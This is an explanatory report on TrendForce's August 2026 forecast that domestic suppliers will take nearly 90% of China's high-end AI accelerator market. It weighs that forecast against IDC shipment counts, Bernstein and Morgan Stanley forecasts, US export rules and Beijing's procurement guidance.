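# The August 2026 forecast that domestic chips will take 90% of China's AI accelerator market

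## The forecast and the market it describes

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to train or run artificial intelligence models in a data centre. Chinese companies used to buy most of theirs from Nvidia, the American company that leads the world market. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful chips to China since October 2022, and the Chinese government has pressed Chinese companies to buy domestic ones. On 10 August 2026 TrendForce, a market research firm in Taipei, forecast that Chinese suppliers would take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026.

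Anton Shilov's 18 August article in Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, brought the forecast to a wider public. The market share figure comes from TrendForce. Shilov added that two Chinese companies, Cambricon and Huawei, would probably gain the most, and he credited DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news and research company, for their names.

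### What TrendForce forecast

TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) says domestic products are "on track to capture nearly 90%" of the high-end market. Almost five months of the year remained, so the figure is partly a guess about deliveries and policy. TrendForce limits the full analysis to paying subscribers, and its public summary doesn't specify whether the 90% is a share of cards (a card is one accelerator as shipped for a server), money or computing power.

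The forecast covers only the "high-end" part of the market. The August summary doesn't define the term, but TrendForce's earlier *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth* (2025) uses it for AI chips that rely heavily on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the processor, while mid-range products mostly use graphics memory. A cheaper card with graphics memory would probably fall outside the 90% but would still be included in a count of all accelerators.

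TrendForce based the forecast on barriers to foreign chips and progress in Chinese industry. Reports that summer suggested that China might ease its limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 chip, which the United States had become willing to license for export there, but after checking with suppliers, TrendForce considered successful shipments "highly uncertain". TrendForce also expected government support to go first to the more promising Chinese suppliers, and it saw Chinese industry maturing in advanced manufacturing, packaging and cooling. A large inflow of H200s in the autumn would have undercut the forecast no matter how well the Chinese suppliers did.

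Between December 2025 and August 2026, TrendForce raised its forecast for domestic chips, but perhaps by much less than the headline figures of 50% and 90% imply. TrendForce's *China’s CSPs and OEMs likely to Actively Procure H200* (2025), published on 9 December, forecast that domestic chips would take about 50% of the high-end market in 2026 and imports such as the H200 nearly 30%, which left about a fifth unassigned. In June, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported that TrendForce now gave foreign suppliers 21%, Chinese chip suppliers 56%, and chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves 23%. If the unassigned fifth in December was also the internet companies' own chips, TrendForce's domestic total rose from about 70% in December to 79% in June and nearly 90% in August. The June figures were for China's "AI server market", so the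 totals may not be strictly comparable.

Reporters soon loosened the wording. Shilov's opening sentence gives Chinese accelerators 90% of "the country's domestic market", without mentioning high-end chips. On the day of the forecast, MPAK (2026) wrote in *Китайские компании почти полностью вытеснили AMD и Nvidia* ("Chinese companies have almost completely displaced AMD and Nvidia"), on the Russian site iXBT.com, that the two American firms would fall to 10% of China's AI chip market and that this market would grow by 83%. Shilov instead gives 83% as the expected growth in shipments of high-end processors from Chinese companies.

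If the domestic share was 66% in 2025, according to TrendForce's June figures, Chinese companies sold 66 of every 100 units that year. An 83% increase would take their sales to about 121 units. If that were 90% of the new total, the whole market would have grown by about a third, to 134 units, and foreign sales would have fallen from 34 units to 13.

DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026*, published on 28 April 2026, forecast that Huawei would take more than half of the domestic market, "far ahead" of Cambricon and the other Chinese designers. DIGITIMES also expected Chinese companies to ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators in 2026, an increase of 136%. TrendForce, another Taiwanese firm, put the growth of Chinese high-end shipments at 83%.

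### What accelerators do

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, and using it mostly means multiplying and adding grids of them. An accelerator does thousands of simple calculations at the same time, so it suits this work far better than an ordinary processor, which handles a few streams of instructions quickly. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's trade association, uses "accelerator" broadly for the high-performance chips behind advanced AI applications, from language processing to autonomous systems (SIA, 2025).

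AI accelerators come in two broad designs. A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a general-purpose parallel processor, first developed for drawing images but now used for many kinds of calculation. Nvidia and AMD sell GPUs. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) handles a narrower set of tasks but can do them with less power or at lower cost, so a company that runs the same few models for hundreds of millions of users has good reason to design one. In August 2026 SEMI, an international association of chip-equipment and materials companies, said that general-purpose and custom chips serve different workloads and that neither replaces the other. It cited a TrendForce estimate that ASIC systems would make up 27.8% of AI server shipments worldwide in 2026.

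TrendForce's forecast of nearly 90% covers both parts of what it calls "domestic GPUs + proprietary ASICs". These labels are loose, since Huawei's Ascend chips are not strictly GPUs. The practical division is between companies that sell chips to others and internet companies that design chips mainly for their own data centres. The second group is growing. Li (2026), in *China's AI labs race to build custom AI chips*, reported in July that China's leading model developers were moving further into chip design because of rising demand for inference, tighter American controls, and limits on Huawei's production capacity and software.

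Developers train a model by adjusting its numerical parameters over a large body of data. Running the finished model for users is called inference. A large training run may occupy thousands of accelerators for weeks, and they must exchange results constantly, so fast links between chips and reliable software matter as much as the speed of each chip. Inference is easier to divide, because one server or a small group of servers can answer a user's request while other machines handle the rest. Weaker chips can do useful inference work if there are enough of them.

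Software adds to the difference. Developers have used Nvidia's chips through a software layer called CUDA for well over a decade, and Huawei's equivalent for its Ascend chips is CANN. Moving a model from one to the other takes engineering time, and the work is usually harder for training than for inference. A supplier can therefore do well in inference and still be weak in training, which is roughly how *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) described the Chinese market in late July.

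### From design to server

Most companies that sell AI chips design them and then send the plans to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. The foundry builds the circuits on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cuts it into individual chips. Some chips have defects, and the proportion that work is called the yield. When the yield is low, the same factory produces fewer usable chips and each one costs more.

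American rules keep Chinese designers of high-end AI chips from using Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest foundry and the maker of Nvidia's accelerators. These designers depend instead on SMIC, China's leading foundry. TrendForce (2025) listed Huawei, Cambricon, T-Head, Kunlunxin and three smaller designers among the companies that use one SMIC process, N+2, for their high-end products, so they compete for the same production lines. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, reported poor yields on SMIC's 7-nanometre-class processes, which include N+2. It also reported that Huawei was setting up its own factories, which could free some of SMIC's capacity for Cambricon and others.

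The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips and connects them to the processor through a very wide path, so that data arrives fast enough to keep the calculating circuits busy. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all HBM. Advanced packaging joins the processor and the HBM stacks on a shared base; TSMC's version is called CoWoS. The package goes onto a card, several cards (often eight) go into a server, and a data centre links many servers. Chinese suppliers increasingly sell supernodes, which connect large numbers of accelerators so closely that they work as one machine, partly to make up for weaker individual chips.

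A shortage anywhere along this chain limits the number of finished cards. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* reports that Chinese companies face severe restrictions in advanced chip manufacturing, HBM and CoWoS packaging, and that the gap between supply and demand is widening.

The domestic share is the percentage of accelerators supplied to China that come from Chinese companies, wherever the chips were fabricated. A Huawei card with Korean memory counts as domestic, so a 90% share would not show that China could make 90% of its accelerators without foreign parts or machinery.

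### Measuring a chip's computing power

American export rules sort chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). It is the number of operations that a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. The formula includes bit length because a chip processes short numbers faster than long ones, so a raw count of operations would overstate the performance of a chip whose maker reported only its speed on short numbers.

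Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* lists the H200 at 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The chip's TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. It is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the product is the same.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, used this measure, TPP, to decide which chips might go to China. For chips with a TPP below 21,000, it replaced a presumption of refusing a licence with case-by-case review, subject to conditions (BIS, 2026). AMD's MI325X performs 1,300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 20,800, just under the limit. TPP does not measure how fast data reaches the processor, and BIS set a separate memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 gigabytes a second, which the H200 meets with 4,800.

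TPP also helps in interpreting market shares. A count of cards gives an H200 the same weight as a small inference card with a fraction of its performance, so the domestic share of a year's deliveries can be quite different in cards than in computing power.

### The suppliers and the market in 2025

Nvidia sells GPUs and the CUDA software that goes with them. Two of its Hopper-generation chips come up often in discussions of the Chinese market: the H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with US export rules for China, and the more powerful H200. AMD, the other American supplier, has a much smaller presence in China.

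Huawei, the telecommunications equipment maker in Shenzhen, designs its Ascend accelerators through a subsidiary, HiSilicon. It runs them in its own cloud service and also sells them. TrendForce's *China Continues to Enhance AI Chip Self-Sufficiency* (2023) reports that Baidu, an early customer, ordered more than a thousand for about 200 servers, although it had its own chip business, Kunlunxin. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, also has a chip unit, T-Head.

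Cambricon is an independent chip designer listed in Shanghai. It depends almost entirely on data centres, with cloud products accounting for 99.98% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to TrendForce's *China’s AI Chip Makers Make Waves*. Hygon, also listed in Shanghai, designs general server processors as well as accelerators.

The most detailed public count of these companies' 2025 shipments comes from IDC, an American market research firm. Che and Chen (2026), in *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market as Nvidia's lead shrinks*, reported it for Reuters on 1 April after seeing IDC's report. IDC counts cards and covers accelerators in general, while TrendForce covers only high-end ones.

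| Supplier | Cards shipped in China, 2025 | Share of all cards |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nvidia | about 2,200,000 | 55% |
| Huawei | about 812,000 | 20% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | about 265,000 | 7% |
| AMD | about 160,000 | 4% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | about 116,000 | 3% |
| Cambricon | about 116,000 | 3% |
| Hygon | about 83,000 | 2% |
| Other Chinese makers | about 250,000 | 6% |
| **All Chinese makers** | **about 1,650,000** | **41%** |
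| **Whole market** | **about 4,000,000** | **100%** |

Shilov's August article also presents the same numbers in a table labeled as TrendForce data, though the text beside it credits the Chinese news site Guancha.cn. They are almost certainly IDC's, because they match the Reuters figures company by company and Tom's Hardware, which published the article, had earlier credited them to IDC, through Reuters, in *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. The wrong label makes the 90% look like the next point in a series that starts at 41%. TrendForce put the foreign share in 2025 at 34% and IDC put it at 59%, so the two firms cannot have been measuring the same thing.

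According to IDC's table, Nvidia and AMD together shipped about 2.36 million cards to China in 2025. If the market stayed at 4 million cards and Chinese companies took 90% of it, the two American firms would be left with 400,000.

There are three main views of the market in 2026. TrendForce holds that trade restrictions and Beijing's support for domestic chips have displaced foreign suppliers so quickly that Chinese companies will take about 90% of high-end sales within the year. Others think Nvidia is losing China more slowly, and they can point to IDC's count for the first half of 2026, reported in Eastmoney's *华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达* (2026), in which Nvidia still led Huawei by 678,000 cards to 572,000. A third group accepts that the domestic share is high but attributes it to scarcity, with foreign chips largely shut out and Chinese factories unable to meet demand.

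## The case that Chinese chips take about nine-tenths in 2026

Analysts who expect a domestic share near 90% think Chinese companies will nearly double their accelerator deliveries in 2026 while the US and Chinese governments keep most foreign chips out. Their forecast doesn't depend on Chinese chips being as good as Nvidia's, and TrendForce doesn't think they are.

### TrendForce's argument

TrendForce's forecast is based partly on its expectation that the H200, the strongest rival to Chinese chips, will be mostly absent from China in 2026. In December 2025, TrendForce rated the H200 above every Chinese accelerator and expected China's cloud companies and server makers to buy it aggressively if they could. But the US government still had to settle the details of its export rules, and the Chinese authorities could block or restrict the chip in their own review. In August 2026, TrendForce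 still considered deliveries highly uncertain.

In its annual report for fiscal 2026, Nvidia described itself as "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market and left data-centre revenue from China out of its outlook, Tom's Hardware reported. The Associated Press, in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), attributed the loss partly to timing. American controls first held up the H200, and by the time President Trump agreed to its sale, Beijing had switched to promoting domestic chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the news agency that Nvidia had held about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, and acknowledged that its Chinese competitors had become "giants".

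There are two reasons to be cautious about this evidence. A company that can't predict whether it will get licences has good reason to leave the revenue out of its outlook, even if it expects some. Huang has also long argued against the controls, and a severe loss in China supports his argument.

The government is pressing buyers to choose domestic chips. Demand is concentrated in a few internet companies, so a change of policy at one can move the whole market. In August, TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* (2026) reported that ByteDance, TikTok's owner and China's largest server buyer, was shifting to local chips because of geopolitical constraints. Baidu was speeding up work on its own chips and launching supernodes to run Chinese language models.

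Chips that internet companies design for themselves matter to the forecast because they remove demand from the open market. Frank Kung, a research manager at TrendForce, said in June that this segment would "continue to scale up", as Deng reported. A company that has paid for a chip design and adapted its software to it also has less reason to return to Nvidia if imports resume.

Finally, TrendForce counts on progress in manufacturing, packaging and cooling to increase supply. Cooling matters more than it used to because Chinese suppliers are putting many processors close together in supernodes. The public part of TrendForce's analysis gives no production volumes or yields for these improvements. The only public measure of their expected effect is its forecast that Chinese companies' high-end shipments will grow by more than 83%.

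DIGITIMES expects faster growth and gives similar reasons: government policy, the expansion of cloud data centres and an unstable supply of American accelerators. It forecasts 2.123 million Chinese accelerators in 2026, up 136%, which implies about 900,000 in 2025. An 83% increase from that base would give about 1.65 million, nearly half a million fewer.

Company results for the first half of 2026 make rapid growth look plausible. TrendForce's news service reported that revenue rose 108% from a year earlier at Cambricon and 147% at Moore Threads, a Beijing GPU designer. Hygon expected an increase of 56% to 70%. These figures measure revenue, so higher prices could account for part of the growth. They also leave out Huawei, which ships more accelerators than all three together, so they can't confirm 83% growth across the industry.

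The shortages of manufacturing capacity, memory and packaging that TrendForce described in June are consistent with this forecast. Production can grow by 83% and still fall well short of demand, and a shortage of Chinese chips doesn't lower the domestic share if buyers can't get foreign ones either.

### How the forecast moved

Arithmetic suggests that most of the change between TrendForce's successive forecasts was in what it expected of foreign suppliers, even though the forecasts look like a steady upgrade of China's chip industry.

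For every 100 high-end accelerators China bought in 2025, the August forecast implies it will buy 121 Chinese and 13 foreign ones in 2026. In December, TrendForce expected the high-end market to grow by more than 60% in 2026 and foreign chips to take nearly 30% of it, which implies about 112 Chinese chips and 48 foreign ones.

TrendForce did not publish a growth rate with its June shares. If it already expected Chinese shipments to grow by 83%, domestic sales would reach 121. If that were 79% of the market, total sales would be 153 and foreign sales 32.

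| TrendForce's figures | Foreign share | Domestic share | Foreign chips | Domestic chips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2025 | 34% | 66% | 34 | 66 |
| 2026, as forecast in December 2025 | nearly 30% | about 70% | 48 | 112 |
| 2026, as forecast in June 2026 | 21% | 79% | 32 | 121 |
| 2026, as forecast in August 2026 | just over 10% | nearly 90% | 13 | 121 |

On these assumptions, TrendForce's forecast growth for Chinese chips rose only from about 70% to 83% between December and August, while its forecast for foreign chips went from an increase of about 40% to a fall of about 60%. With the 48 foreign chips implied by the December forecast, the same Chinese output would have given domestic chips about 72% of the market.

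The calculation treats all three forecasts as covering the same market, although the June one was for the "AI server market". That label is probably close to interchangeable with "high-end AI chip market", since TrendForce's August summary switched from the latter to "high-end AI server market" within two paragraphs, with no sign that it meant a different market.

Much of the apparent jump from 50% in December to 90% in August comes from a difference in which chips were counted. The 50% almost certainly left out chips that internet companies design for themselves. TrendForce's December release discussed those chips separately from Chinese chip makers' products and left a fifth of the market unassigned. In June, TrendForce put the internet companies' chips at 20% of the market for 2025 and 23% for 2026, which fits that gap. Including them therefore accounts for about 20 of the 40 points between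 the two headline figures, and the other 20 are a real revision. The rise from 79% in June to nearly 90% in August also looks like a revision, though a somewhat narrower market definition in August could account for part of it.

### Bernstein's forecast

Bernstein, an American investment research firm, predicted a collapse in Nvidia's share before TrendForce did. Its most widely quoted estimates give Nvidia 66% of the Chinese market in 2024, 40% in 2025 and 8% in 2026. TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025) reported the 8% forecast on 5 December 2025. Washington approved H200 exports three days later, so Bernstein made the forecast without knowing of that decision.

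The 8% is for Nvidia alone, and the other 92% includes AMD, which Bernstein expected to take about 12%, according to TMTPost. KrASIA's *Moore Threads and peers bring China AI chip independence closer*, a Nikkei Asia article from January 2026, put the Chinese suppliers' combined share at around 80%. The three figures add up to 100%, so Bernstein's domestic share was almost the same as TrendForce's 79% in June and about ten points below the August forecast.

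The forecast's 12% share for AMD is odd, because IDC counted AMD at 4% of cards in 2025 and the barriers that shut out Nvidia also apply to AMD. If AMD had stayed at 4% and Chinese suppliers had taken up the difference, Bernstein's figures would have given a domestic share of 88%.

News reports disagree about Bernstein's estimate of Nvidia's market share in 2025. TMTPost gave 54%, while TrendForce's *Chinese Firms Reportedly Raise Domestic AI Chip Budget Share* gave about 40% in July 2026. Li's *Huawei matches Nvidia in China's AI chip market* reported in January that Bernstein considered Huawei and Nvidia level, which rules out 54% for Nvidia. The 54% figure may come from an older version of Bernstein's estimates. However, it is close to IDC's 55%, and predicting a fall to 8% in one year is bolder if Nvidia started at 54% than if it started at 40%.

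The press reports don't make clear what Bernstein's percentages measure. Sergey Diakov, in an undated article on the website Aigazine, reported the forecast in dollars, with a Chinese market worth $37 billion in 2025 and $69 billion in 2027, and about $12 billion in accelerator revenue for Huawei in 2026. Bernstein also gave Huawei about half the market in 2026. If the 2026 market falls between those two totals, half of it would be at least $18.5 billion, so $12 billion can't be a 50% share. Bernstein may have calculated the shares by number of cards or against actual supply, or Diakov may have combined figures from different reports.

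Diakov also reported a longer forecast from Bernstein, in which Chinese suppliers take 93% of sales in 2028 and produce $91 billion of chips, slightly more than Chinese demand of $88 billion. TrendForce expects a similar share in 2026. Bernstein's forecast depends on China producing enough chips to meet its own demand, while much of TrendForce's recent revision came from the absence of foreign chips.

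Bernstein forecast a domestic share of around 80% eight months before TrendForce's August release. That supports TrendForce's forecast but doesn't independently confirm the 90% figure, and both firms assume that Beijing will keep favouring domestic chips even when Washington is willing to allow US chip sales.

### What Beijing requires of buyers

The Chinese government has used several measures to move buyers to domestic chips. Some apply only to government departments or publicly funded projects. The government has pressured private companies, which buy most of the accelerators, mainly through unpublished instructions.

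**State-funded data centres.** In November 2025 Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that the government had told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Regulators had ordered projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and would decide on more advanced projects case by case. Reuters called the measure guidance, and the government did not publish it, but it works like a binding rule for the projects it covers, since operators ordered to remove installed chips have little choice. Its reach depends on how officials define state funding, because local governments have supported many data centres through land, cheap power or investment.

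**The "secure and reliable" list.** This measure has the clearest published basis. Fortune (2024), citing the Financial Times, reported that China's finance and industry ministries issued procurement guidelines on 26 December 2023 requiring government departments to use "safe and reliable" processors. The same day, a state testing agency published its list of approved processors, all from Chinese suppliers. The guidelines were aimed at the main processors in computers and servers, the kind Intel and AMD make, and the list had no separate category for AI accelerators.

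Two reports differ on when AI chips joined the government procurement list. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Adds Huawei, Cambricon AI Chips to Procurement List* cites a December 2025 Financial Times report that the industry ministry had approved AI processors from Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese companies. The ministry did not comment, according to Tom's Hardware's *China starts list of government-approved AI hardware suppliers*. The first official notice came on 26 May 2026. DIGITIMES's *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* reports that two state evaluation centres had listed nine Chinese chips for training and inference, all with "Level I" security certification.

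The May list had two chips from Huawei, the Ascend 310 and 910, and two from Alibaba's T-Head. The others came from the Chinese chip designers Biren, Hygon, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads. Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list* noted that Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin were missing. Cambricon's absence is hard to reconcile with the Financial Times report of December. That report may have been based on a separate, unpublished list, or Cambricon may have lost its approval in the formal evaluation.

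The list is binding on government departments but not on ByteDance or Tencent, and its AI chip entries were published only in May 2026. It seems to matter little to some suppliers. Cambricon's revenue doubled in the first half of the year even though its chips were not on the May list. Its largest customer is reportedly ByteDance, which had placed advance orders for 200,000 chips, according to TrendForce.

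On 9 June 2026 Bloomberg reported that China was preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national grid of data centres. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, and other government bodies were still drafting the plan, according to The Edge Singapore's version of the story, *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*. Domestic suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips (Tom's Hardware, *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*). The state-owned carriers China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centres. Most of the money would come from very long-term government bonds and state investment funds, and the rest from bank loans and private capital (The Decoder).

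Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) traced the investment figure to January 2025, when three government bodies issued guidelines for national data infrastructure and officials projected investment of around 2 trillion yuan over five years. Trivium, a research firm that follows Chinese policy, called the sum "peanuts". It comes to about 400 billion yuan ($59 billion) a year and has to cover more than chips. Part of the wider programme aims to get more from existing hardware. According to DigiChina's *Forum* on China's 15th Five-Year Plan, the national computing network is meant to pool capacity and send work to underused data centres.

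The grid probably has little effect on the domestic share in 2026, because the plan was still a draft in June and construction would take years. As Bloomberg described it, the 80% requirement would leave up to a fifth of the technology open to foreign suppliers, though The Decoder concluded that it would effectively shut out Nvidia and AMD. The requirement covers the technology as a whole, and it is unclear from published accounts whether chips alone would have to reach 80%. The plan is better evidence of what officials want than of the 2026 share. Their 80% minimum for a state-run network was ten points below the 90% that TrendForce forecast two months later for the whole high-end market.

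Beijing urged Chinese technology companies to avoid Nvidia's H20, and the chip became harder to obtain, according to Bloomberg reporting that TrendForce summarised in July 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that the government also told companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations. American regulators require Chinese customers to use any H200s they order only inside China, so a company that follows both rules cannot install an H200 anywhere.

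These instructions are informal guidance, with no published text, penalty or start date. Companies still take them seriously because the same government decides on import approvals, and large internet companies depend on its goodwill for much else. Beijing can also easily withdraw the instructions or exempt favoured companies without amending a law, which is one reason reports of an easing on the H200 recurred during 2026.

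TrendForce's 90% forecast therefore depends heavily on guidance, the least formal of these measures. China's largest internet companies are driving the growth in demand, as Deng reported, but neither the procurement list nor the limits on state-funded data centres cover facilities those companies pay for themselves. The forecast will hold only if they keep following guidance or import controls leave them no alternative.

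A Bloomberg survey suggests that many buyers would choose a more even mix. Executives at Chinese companies said domestic products made up 30% of their AI accelerator budgets, and they expected 46% over the following 12 months, according to TrendForce's July summary. Budgets show planned spending, and the survey may give a small company as much weight as ByteDance, so the 46% isn't an estimate of market share. Still, these companies planned to spend more than half of their accelerator budgets on foreign products. If Chinese suppliers do take 90% of the high-end market in 2026, the companies will probably have left much of that foreign budget unspent, or used it for computing outside China or for Chinese chips that weren't their first choice.

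## The case that Nvidia is losing China more slowly

Other analysts also expect Chinese chips to replace most of Nvidia's in China, but only towards the end of the decade. They can point to Nvidia's large remaining sales there and to the years China will need to expand production. Few dispute that China is moving towards domestic chips. *US chip exports unlikely to derail China’s local production push* (2026), a February briefing from Oxford Economics, argued that China would keep pursuing self-sufficiency even if the United States allowed H200 exports.

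### IDC's count for the first half of 2026

The best evidence for a slower decline is IDC's count of accelerator shipments in China from January to June 2026. Nvidia was still the largest supplier, with 678,000 cards and 34% of the market, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), which drew on an IDC report seen by Reuters. Nvidia's shipments fell 44% from a year earlier, while Huawei's rose from more than 300,000 to 572,000. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments.

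| Supplier | Cards, January–June 2026 | Share | Share in all of 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% | 55% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% | 20% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 133,000 | 7% | 7% |
| Cambricon | about 100,000 | 5% | 3% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | about 80,000 | 4% | 3% |
| Hygon | about 60,000 | 3% | 2% |
| **All Chinese makers** | **about 1,290,000** | **64%** | **41%** |
| **Whole market** | **2,008,000** | **100%** | **100%** |

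The card numbers for Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon are estimates based on their rounded market shares. They agree with Eastmoney's range of 50,000 to 100,000 cards for each of the three and for Moore Threads. The combined 64% comes from the brokerage Central China Securities, in 金融界's *中原证券：AI芯片国产化率提升至64%* (2026) ("Central China Securities: domestic share of AI chips rises to 64%"). It fits IDC's figures if AMD and any other foreign suppliers held about 2%.

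IDC also divided the market by type of chip. 劉 (2026), in *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44%* ("First-half 2026 data: Nvidia's AI chip shipments in China fall 44%"), reported that GPU shipments fell 26% to 991,000. Shipments of other accelerators grew by nearly 80% to 1.016 million, exceeding GPU shipments for the first time. IDC puts Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon in the non-GPU group.

Since GPUs are the most common chips for training, the figures suggest that Chinese chips are replacing Nvidia's most quickly in inference. The evidence is indirect, because IDC sorts chips by type of design rather than use, and customers can also train models on Huawei's Ascend chips.

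IDC reportedly gave the four Chinese companies 95% of the non-GPU market, but their cards in the table add up to about 885,000, or 87% of that market. Rounding can't explain the difference. The 95% may measure something other than cards, or one of the figures may be wrong.

#### How fast Nvidia's share is falling

IDC's figures also give a rough estimate of the pace of Nvidia's decline. If 678,000 cards was a 44% fall, Nvidia shipped about 1.21 million in the first half of 2025. IDC counted about 2.2 million for the full year, leaving 0.99 million for the second half. The growth rates for GPUs and other accelerators give the size of the whole market in the same way.

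| Period | Nvidia cards | All cards | Nvidia's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| January–June 2025 | 1.21 million | 1.91 million | 63% |
| July–December 2025 | 0.99 million | 2.09 million | 47% |
| January–June 2026 | 0.68 million | 2.01 million | 34% |

Nvidia's market share fell by about 16 percentage points in one half-year and 13 in the next. Another fall of that size would take it to about 20% in the second half of 2026, which would be a fast decline but slower than TrendForce forecasts.

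The Chinese suppliers' growth looks less dramatic over the same half-years. Huawei shipped about 812,000 cards in 2025, more than 300,000 of them in the first half and so at most about 510,000 in the second. It shipped 572,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly double the figure from a year earlier but possibly as little as 12% more than in the previous six months. T-Head shipped 133,000, almost exactly half its 2025 total. The whole market shrank slightly from the second half of 2025, so the Chinese companies did not fully replace the cards that Nvidia stopped shipping.

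IDC expected a stronger second half. It forecast that total shipments would grow 19% in 2026 and that GPU shipments would fall only 9%, according to 劉. Since 4 million cards shipped in 2025, that growth implies about 4.76 million in 2026, including 2.75 million after June. Even if Nvidia shipped nothing more, the 678,000 cards it had already shipped would be 14% of the year's total. That doesn't refute TrendForce's forecast, because its 90% covers only high-end chips.

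The GPU forecast is harder to believe. China bought between 2.4 million and 2.7 million GPUs in 2025, depending on how many of the smaller Chinese makers' products count as GPUs. A 9% fall would leave at least about 1.2 million for the second half of 2026, at least a fifth more than in the first half. Chinese GPU makers such as Hygon and Moore Threads could supply part of the increase, but they are small, and Nvidia halted its China shipments in November, after IDC made its forecast.

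#### How IDC counts

Press reports of IDC's counts don't explain how IDC collects the data. Research firms usually combine company disclosures with information from suppliers, distributors and buyers. A listed company like Cambricon is probably easier to track this way than Huawei, which is privately held, or Nvidia, whose cards often reach users inside other companies' servers.

IDC did not break down Nvidia's 34% share by product or say whether it includes the B200 and B300, according to 凤凰网's *IDC：本土对手崛起 英伟达在华数据中心AI芯片份额降至34%* (2026) ("IDC: as local rivals rise, Nvidia's share of China's data-centre AI chips falls to 34%"). Both chips belong to the Blackwell generation, which Nvidia cannot legally sell in China. The figure therefore doesn't show how much of Nvidia's remaining share comes from sales it could repeat.

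Huawei disputes Nvidia's lead. In mid-September Xu Zhijun, one of its rotating chairmen, said Nvidia's share was hard to measure but Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia on the data Huawei could collect, according to Eastmoney. Xu has an interest in Huawei coming out ahead. But IDC's count stops in June, when Huawei was only 106,000 cards behind and gaining, so even if that count is right, Huawei could have passed Nvidia by September.

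### What corporate buyers plan

In a Bloomberg Intelligence survey released on 7 July 2026, Chinese executives expected the domestic share of their accelerator budgets to rise from 30% to 46% within a year. Gao (2026) reports in *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia’s advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers* that the survey questioned 60 executives at software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies. Many were evaluating accelerators from Hygon and Cambricon, although Nvidia's products remained popular. Four-fifths said their total infrastructure spending was over budget, mostly because AI projects cost so much.

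Sixty people is a small sample. If Bloomberg Intelligence had chosen them at random, the 80% figure for overspending would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Gao does not report how much the answers on budget shares varied, but if they typically differed from the average by 25 points, the margin would be about 6 points. An increase from 30% to 46% is therefore unlikely to be an accident of sampling, especially as the same executives gave both figures. If Bloomberg Intelligence divided the executives evenly, there were about 15 per industry, too few to support comparisons between industries.

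The survey is useful evidence about ordinary corporate buyers but poor evidence about the national market, more because of which companies it covers than how many. Its four industries leave out telecom operators and government departments, which face the strongest pressure to buy Chinese chips. Internet companies, the largest buyers, could appear only under software. Executives may also overstate their plans to buy domestic products, since the subject is politically sensitive.

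These ordinary buyers seem to be changing suppliers gradually. If the domestic share of their budgets kept rising by 16 points a year, it would reach 90% in about 2030. This straight-line projection is crude, and some larger buyers may move faster. According to Eastmoney, Tencent executives said in June that the company would bring in more domestic chips in the second half of 2026, for its own use and for customers.

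### Morgan Stanley's forecasts

Morgan Stanley forecast in April 2026 that Chinese suppliers would hold 86% of a $67 billion Chinese AI chip market in 2030. It put their 2026 sales at about $21 billion, according to *Huawei’s AI chip sales surge as Nvidia stalls in China*, an article on the Financial Times's Chinese site. TrendForce expects them to have a slightly higher share in 2026, but its forecast covers only high-end chips.

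Morgan Stanley's argument is mainly about cost. Its *China's AI Accelerators*, dated 26 April, reports that leading model developers, including MiniMax and Zhipu, were willing to use domestic chips if the cost per token was competitive. A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or produces. The bank estimated that Chinese accelerators could cost 30% to 60% less to own and run than the Nvidia processors available in China, and that the best Chinese chips could match Nvidia's cost per token in inference.

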